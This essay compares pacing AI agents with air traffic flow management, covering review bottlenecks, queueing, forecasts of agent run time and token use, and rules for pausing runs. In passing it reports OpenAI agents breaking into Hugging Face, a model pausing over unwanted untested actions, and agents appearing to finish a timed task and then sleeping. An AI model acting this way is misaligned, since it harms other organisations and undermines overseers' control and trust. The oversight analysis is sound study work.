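The most detailed evidence comes from a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double pull requests per engineer by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for other trends.

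The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. The study's main estimate, which allows for company-wide changes, is an increase to 1.46 times the earlier level. Even that figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

Reviewers had to deal with the whole increase, whatever caused it.

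| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People who review them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These figures imply that each reviewer looked at roughly 1.6 times as many pull requests as before but commented on only about 1.1 times as many. Reviewers mostly kept up by approving more changes without comment. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the time available for each line probably fell even further.

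The company relied more on automated review and, late in the study, began approving some changes automatically. If it had kept the old level of review, the number of finished changes would have grown more slowly. An approval rule slows the pace of work only if the organization is willing to let work wait.

It is less clear whether the reduced human review did harm. Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the share that needed a quick fix rose, but He and colleagues point out that these measures can miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the increase may be larger than at a typical firm.

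*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a broader study of public code from 224 organizations, suggests that review is weakest among the heaviest users of agents. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI. For "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once, the share was below 30%. But that group's share was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI is not the only reason it is low.

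### Stopping agents completely

Some stops are automatic and brief. If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, HiveMind blocks all new requests for ten seconds, then sends a single request to test whether the service has recovered. The pause gives an overloaded server time to catch up.

A company may also stop agents because of what they are doing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks because it had taken kinds of unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI used what it learned to build new tests.

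A larger stop followed the same summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it immediately paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code. It also paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

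Slowing the agents down would have been a poor substitute for stopping them. An agent that breaks into another company's systems does harm at any speed, and OpenAI had no way to know how much of this activity outsiders could tolerate. Stopping the agents completely requires less information than choosing a good limit, but it also halts all the harmless work.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule for when to pause a single run. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious security violation and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the run. The rule covers training and tests in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools, and all tool use by its Astra model. The monitoring adds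 an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

Up to an hour could therefore pass between the first concern and the pause. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time, and 1,000 such agents would take 360,000. Unless OpenAI also limits how fast the agents can act, the rule restricts how long a suspicious run can continue but not how many actions it can take.

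## What does the contrast suggest for pacing agents?

The aviation evidence suggests pacing agents at whatever resource is short, only while it is short, and keeping a simple limit in reserve. No published work appears to compare miles-in-trail restrictions or metering with ways of pacing AI agents, so these lessons are untested analogies. Waiting is less of a problem for most agents than for aircraft, but agents multiply quickly and the length of their tasks is hard to predict.

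### The closest comparisons

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes limiting how much AI-generated material reaches patent examiners, courts and journal reviewers, without judging whether any of it is correct. It compares this with traffic signals, hospital queues, electricity grids and communication networks, but not with aviation. The paper is theoretical, and Naito has not calibrated it against real review times.

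Other authors mention air traffic for different purposes. ebarroca, in *Provider Limits Are an Architecture Problem*, uses "air traffic control" as a metaphor for a program that coordinates agents' calls to a model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control as a worked example of human oversight. *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow* describes the reverse case, in which software agents manage aircraft by setting spacing, ground holds and new routes.

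### One reviewer and four agents

Suppose one person reviews the work of four agents and needs five minutes per item, which allows 12 items an hour. Agent A has nine items ready, and agents B, C and D have one each.

A fixed share might give each agent one review every 20 minutes. That would work well if all four were equally busy, because four reviews fill 20 minutes. Here, the reviewer checks one item from each agent in the first 20 minutes, and after that only agent A has work left. The reviewer then checks A's items one at a time, waiting 15 minutes between them. The reviewer uses only six of the 12 review slots in the first hour and finishes the last review at minute 165.

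With one shared schedule, the reviewer takes all 12 items back to back and finishes at minute 60. Items are done, on average, after 32.5 minutes instead of 67.5. The fixed share wastes time because it keeps places free for agents that have nothing to submit. The 30-mile restriction on two unequal streams wastes time in the same way.

A shared schedule still needs a rule about order. If agent A's nine items go first, the other three agents wait 45 minutes or more in a queue they did not cause. If the reviewer takes the other agents' items first, those are done by minute 15, and agent A's last item finishes at minute 60.

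The reviewer would also finish at minute 60 without appointments, by taking the next item from a queue whenever they're free. Aircraft need crossing times because they can't stop and wait in the air, but finished agent work can usually wait. Appointments are useful when work has to be ready at a particular time or goes out of date while it waits.

### When some reviews take longer

Now suppose the third and seventh reviews take 20 minutes each. With five-minute appointments, the fourth through seventh items start 15 minutes late, and every item after that starts 30 minutes late. The last review ends at minute 90.

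The scheduler could add slack by making the appointments longer. The table assumes that each item becomes available only at its appointed time.

| Length of appointment | Last review ends | Reviewer's idle time | Longest delay past an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Minute 90 | 0 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 7.5 minutes | Minute 95 | 5 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | Minute 115 | 25 minutes | 10 minutes |
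| 20 minutes | Minute 225 | 135 minutes | 0 minutes |

Appointments of 7.5 minutes, the average length of a review, remove much of the delay while adding little idle time for the reviewer. Removing all of it takes 20-minute appointments, which leave the reviewer idle for more than half the time. The fixed share already has so much slack that it still ends at minute 165, unless the last item is one of the long ones.

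Slack also matters when items arrive at random. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI work:

average wait = [*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)] × [(1 + *c*²) / 2] × *m*

Here, *m* is the average review time, *ρ* is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If one review in six takes 20 minutes and the rest take five, *m* is 7.5 minutes and *c*² is about 0.56. An item then waits 52 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, 23 minutes at 80% and six minutes at 50%. Going from 90% to 80% more than halves the wait but reduces the number of items reviewed from 7.2 an hour to 6.4.

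Real reviews may vary even more than this. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents' proposed code changes tend to either merge immediately or go through repeated failed revisions.

Naito describes a way to protect reviewers from overwork without predicting how long each item will take. An institution can cap the hours its reviewers work, for example at 100 a week, and carry unfinished work over. If it underestimates how long items take, the queue moves more slowly but the reviewers don't work longer hours. If it instead admits 100 hours of estimated work and requires reviewers to finish it that week, it needs a safety margin as large as the likely error in its estimates.

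### Limit the scarce resource, not every stream

In the reviewer example, the only limit that matters is 12 items an hour across all four agents. TBFM sets this kind of limit when it applies one interval to the whole flow at the constraint point. Pacing agents the same way means counting the work that reaches the reviewer or the server, whichever is the bottleneck.

Time-based metering requires somebody who can see all the streams. A company can do this for its own agents and reviewers. But a website that receives requests from the agents of 1,000 companies can't put them on a shared schedule unless the companies cooperate, so it may have to give each company a fixed limit.

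The scarce resource can also change. If the company hires three more reviewers, the testing servers may become the bottleneck, and a limit based on reviewers would then protect the wrong resource.

Rework also adds to the load. Bartolucci and Vivo count the time people spend fixing errors that a review missed. If a review takes five minutes and one item in ten later needs an hour of repair, each item takes an average of 11 minutes of attention. If the same team does the repairs, it can handle about five and a half items an hour instead of 12.

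### Delay work only when it has to wait anyway

At O'Hare and Los Angeles in 2004, much of the time under restrictions looked unnecessary, often because demand was low. The equivalent rule for agents is to let work through until forecast demand exceeds what the resource can handle. If a reviewer can take 12 items an hour and the agents will probably submit 8, there is no reason to hold any back.

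The threshold should be somewhat below full capacity, because long waits begin before demand reaches that level. The rule also depends on a forecast, and a surge of agents can develop too fast to forecast.

It doesn't suit limits meant to contain mistakes, such as a cap on how fast an agent can delete files. Those limits are useful even when the servers are idle, and perhaps more useful at night, when fewer people are watching.

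### Give each limit an end time

Traffic managers at O'Hare seem to have kept restrictions in force through lulls, and a limit on agents can outlast its purpose in the same way. An engineer who halves the number of agents during a server fault may forget to restore the full number afterward, and nobody will complain if the work still gets done, but more slowly.

An expiry time forces someone to renew the limit or let it lapse. When the limit expires, the operator can compare the queue with the forecast and set a better limit next time.

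A safety stop, by contrast, should not expire on its own. If a company pauses an agent because it broke into another system, the pause should last until somebody has found the cause and approved a restart. Otherwise, the agent could resume over a weekend because nobody was there to renew the pause.

### Divide capacity according to demand

When a center reuses a passback that assumes equal traffic, aircraft in a busy stream can wait while a quarter of the merge's capacity goes unused. For agents, a simple alternative is to give each one what it needs, up to an equal share, then divide what remains among those that need more. In the reviewer example, an equal share is three reviews an hour. Agents B, C and D need only one each, so agent A gets the other nine.

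This rule rewards agents for having a lot of work waiting, whether or not the work is valuable. An agent that submits nine rough drafts would get nine times as many reviews as one that combines its work into a single careful proposal. The operator can reduce this incentive by counting minutes of review instead of items, and by capping any one user's share.

### Hold work before it starts

In the Philadelphia trial, holding flights at their departure airports did not lengthen the whole trip. Holding an agent's task before it starts has a similar advantage. A task that hasn't started uses no memory on the server, and nothing in it can go out of date. If the reviewer is three hours behind, code an agent writes now will be three hours old when the reviewer reads it, and colleagues may have changed the files by then.

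*Decoupling Readiness from Release for Tail-Aware Scheduling of Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026) applies this idea to computing. Most systems send each step of an agent's task to the server as soon as it is ready. The proposed scheduler holds ready steps back and uses the congestion it observes to set how many to release, which gives it more time to change the schedule.

Releasing a task at exactly the right moment is harder, because the operator has to know how long the task will take. Agents are poor at estimating this. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents to forecast how long they would need for 222 tasks, including coding, web research and document editing, and then ran the tasks with no time limit.

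| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | Wrong by a factor of 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | Wrong by a factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | Wrong by a factor of 3.8 |

With Astra's typical error, a 15-minute forecast could mean about five minutes or about 44. Most of the forecasts were too high (Sol's were about three times too high on average), so an operator could correct for part of the error. But a single correction can't fix forecasts that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

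These results are still better than those for earlier models. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the actual time on 68 short tasks, and that estimates were off by a factor of five to ten on six longer agent tasks.

Agents also misjudge how many tokens they will use, but in the opposite direction. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. The models underestimated their own use, and their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use. Human ratings of difficulty didn't predict token use well either. About 7% of the problems that experts thought would take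 a person less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

Forecasts of an agent's token use improve once the agent has started, much as TBFM's predictions improve as an aircraft gets closer. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained a program on records of earlier runs to forecast token use and update the forecast after every step. For GPT-5.4 on programming problems, the average error was 144,000 tokens before the start and 80,000 during the run. Across the models and tasks tested, the method was on average about 2% worse than the best competing method before a task began and 28% better once it was under way. *TokenCast* also replayed recorded runs, using the forecasts to control budgets. This used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed budget that let the same share of runs finish. The paper did not test this on live agents.

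The operator can hold work back without forecasting its length by capping the number of items that agents have started but the reviewer hasn't finished, and starting a new task only when a review ends. With a cap of six and reviews that average 7.5 minutes, the reviewer is never more than about 45 minutes behind. If all six tasks are slow, the reviewer may have nothing to do for a while, so the cap has to be large enough to keep a few finished items in reserve. Erzberger's scheduler has aircraft absorb some of their delay in the airspace near the airport for the same reason.

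### Keep a simple limit for when predictions fail

Traffic managers can fall back on miles-in-trail restrictions when storms make metering unreliable. An operator who schedules agents by forecast should likewise keep a limit that doesn't depend on a forecast, such as a cap on the number of agents or unreviewed items.

The fallback has to act quickly enough to help. Microsoft describes a monthly budget cap as a "fail-safe" that can't stop a runaway agent, because the total reaches the cap only after the agent has spent the money. A limit on each run would act sooner.

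A limit that rarely takes effect may also fail when it is needed, because nobody has checked it recently. Switching also causes problems, as air traffic controllers reported when they had to alternate between miles and times. Before an emergency, the operator should test the fallback and decide what will trigger it.

### How reviewers perform under load

A runway's capacity is roughly fixed, but reviewers can approve more items an hour by reading each one less carefully. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites advice to review at most 200 lines of code an hour. At that pace, a five-minute review covers about 17 lines. The median change at the company that He and colleagues studied had grown to 61 lines, which would take 18 minutes.

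*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers the most direct evidence on how reviewers change. It follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had written. As they gained experience with such code:

- their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points
- the effort they put into comments on the code fell by 22%
- the delay before a review grew about 3.5-fold.

The size of the changes stayed about the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The researchers interpret this as habituation under a growing workload. But some reviewers may have learned which changes they could safely trust, and approval rates alone don't show how many defects reviewers missed.

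Surveys show that reviewers feel the pressure. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 3.4 times as many developers agreed as disagreed that keeping up with reviews had been difficult, but respondents did not report a significant change in preventable quality problems. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), about 61% of respondents considered low-effort AI-generated changes from newcomers a problem, but only 26% called it a major one.

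*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that agents' changes are less likely to be reviewed than human ones, but that the gap is narrowing. It also finds that agents' changes merged faster in every month it covers. He et al. found the opposite at their company, where AI-written changes took about 22% longer from start to finish than other changes by the same developer in the same month. Their comparison also accounts for the size of the change, so it is probably the better guide to how AI authorship affects an individual review.

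Sending more work to a tired reviewer could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each review after that. When a program sent all 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% and allowed the rest without review, 42% got through. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue and did not test any people, so the simulation shows only that the effect is possible.

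Bartolucci and Vivo reach a related conclusion without assuming fatigue. In their model, every minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who wants to keep the queue short will sensibly check fewer items as it grows.

This makes an overload of reviewers harder to notice than an overload of aircraft, which soon leads to holding patterns. When a limit on agents is too loose, reviewers may approve work faster, which makes the figures look good. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such overload can go unnoticed for a long time before it leads to a failure. Operators therefore have a reason to limit reviewed work more tightly than the queue length suggests. Naito recommends planting known errors in the work to see how many reviewers catch, and keeping the workload below the level at which mistakes start to increase. *AI Agents Push Humans Out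 of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks to limit fatigue.

### Where agents differ from aircraft

A waiting aircraft burns fuel and must land eventually, whereas a waiting agent uses few resources, and its owner can cancel the task or throw away the result. An overly strict limit on agents therefore often does less harm than one on flights. For example, if nobody will read a research agent's overnight report until morning, a two-hour delay does no harm.

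Waiting does harm some work. An agent that checked a price at noon may place an order at two o'clock based on a price that is no longer available. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite research in which agents failed to allow for the age of their information even when they could see timestamps. After a long pause, the operator should make the agent recheck its facts before it acts.

Agents also can't stop safely at every point. If an agent has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another, a pause leaves the records wrong. The throttle should take effect before or after such a sequence. Similarly, a controller can delay an aircraft in cruise much more easily than one about to touch down.

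The number of aircraft changes slowly, while one user can start hundreds of agents in a few minutes. Naito calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. If the workload triples every year, the same formula gives a delay of less than eight months. A limit on admission keeps the queue short only by turning away a growing share of the work, so pacing can't solve the problem permanently.

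Agents, or the people who run them, can also change their behavior to suit the rule. Suppose each agent may submit one item every 20 minutes. A user with nine items can run nine agents, and if 36 agents each submit an item, 36 items arrive when the reviewer has time for four. The limit should therefore apply to a verified person or company, as Naito proposes. But limiting the number of items encourages users to combine them into larger ones. When the European Patent Office began charging more for patents with many claims, applicants filed fewer claims and kept the same breadth of protection. Naito suggests scoring several features together, such as length and the number of references, but expects AI to learn to get around that too.

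Time limits have the same weakness. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on a task for a set period, and Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs they classified, the agent appeared to finish and then slept. This shows that an agent can meet a rule about time without doing more work, though they don't consider it evidence that the agent was trying to evade monitoring.

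The most important difference between flights and an agent's actions may be how much their risk varies. TBFM can treat most flights alike because each needs one place on the runway. An agent, however, might read 1,000 files harmlessly and do serious damage by deleting one. If a schedule treated every read and deletion alike, the reviewer would spend most of their time on harmless work.

### When a precise schedule is worth the trouble

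A precise schedule can save at most the delay that already exists. In the queueing example, items wait six minutes on average when the reviewer is busy half the time, so even a perfect schedule would save little time. When the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 52 minutes, and better timing could save a lot.

The case for scheduling is strongest for an expensive, heavily used resource that one operator controls, such as a group of servers running similar tasks. The operator can see every request, has records of earlier runs, and can easily change the schedule if a prediction is wrong. *Astraea* (2025) reports that ordering agents' work partly by predicted duration cut completion times by up to 25.5%. A reduction of that size can justify a complicated scheduler when the servers cost millions of dollars.

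A blunt limit is the better choice when the operator knows little about the work, as with a new kind of agent or one that belongs to somebody else. It is easy to explain and check, and it can't fail because of a bad forecast. The delay it adds matters less when the work can wait. When the purpose is to contain damage, a firm maximum is more useful than an efficient schedule, because efficient scheduling also lets an agent do harm faster.

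For human review, the evidence favors a method between the two, a shared queue with a cap on unfinished work. Forecasts of agents' working time are too poor to support appointments, and a fixed share for each agent wastes reviewers' time. A capped shared queue avoids both problems. HiveMind, a program built by Agyemang and colleagues, does something similar for computing by adjusting a simple cap as conditions change. For review, the operator could raise or lower the cap according to how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

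### Why pacing doesn't replace checking

A throttle controls how many actions go ahead and when, but not whether any of them is safe. In the reviewer example, the shared schedule gets all 12 items reviewed in an hour. If one of them would delete a customer database, the schedule only determines when the reviewer sees it. Controllers keep aircraft five miles apart whether or not a restriction is in force, and agents likewise need permissions, tests and review no matter how fast they work.

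Pacing can still improve checking by giving people enough time for it. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the last, and that some errors remain however long the review takes. Suppose 20% of items contain an error, including 2% with an error no reviewer would spot, and every five minutes of review halves the number of detectable errors that remain. After five minutes, 11% of items still have an undetected error. After 20 minutes, about 3% do. A slower pace can bring that figure close to 2% but not below it, so an operator who can't accept a 2% chance of a harmful action has to block that action or make it reversible.
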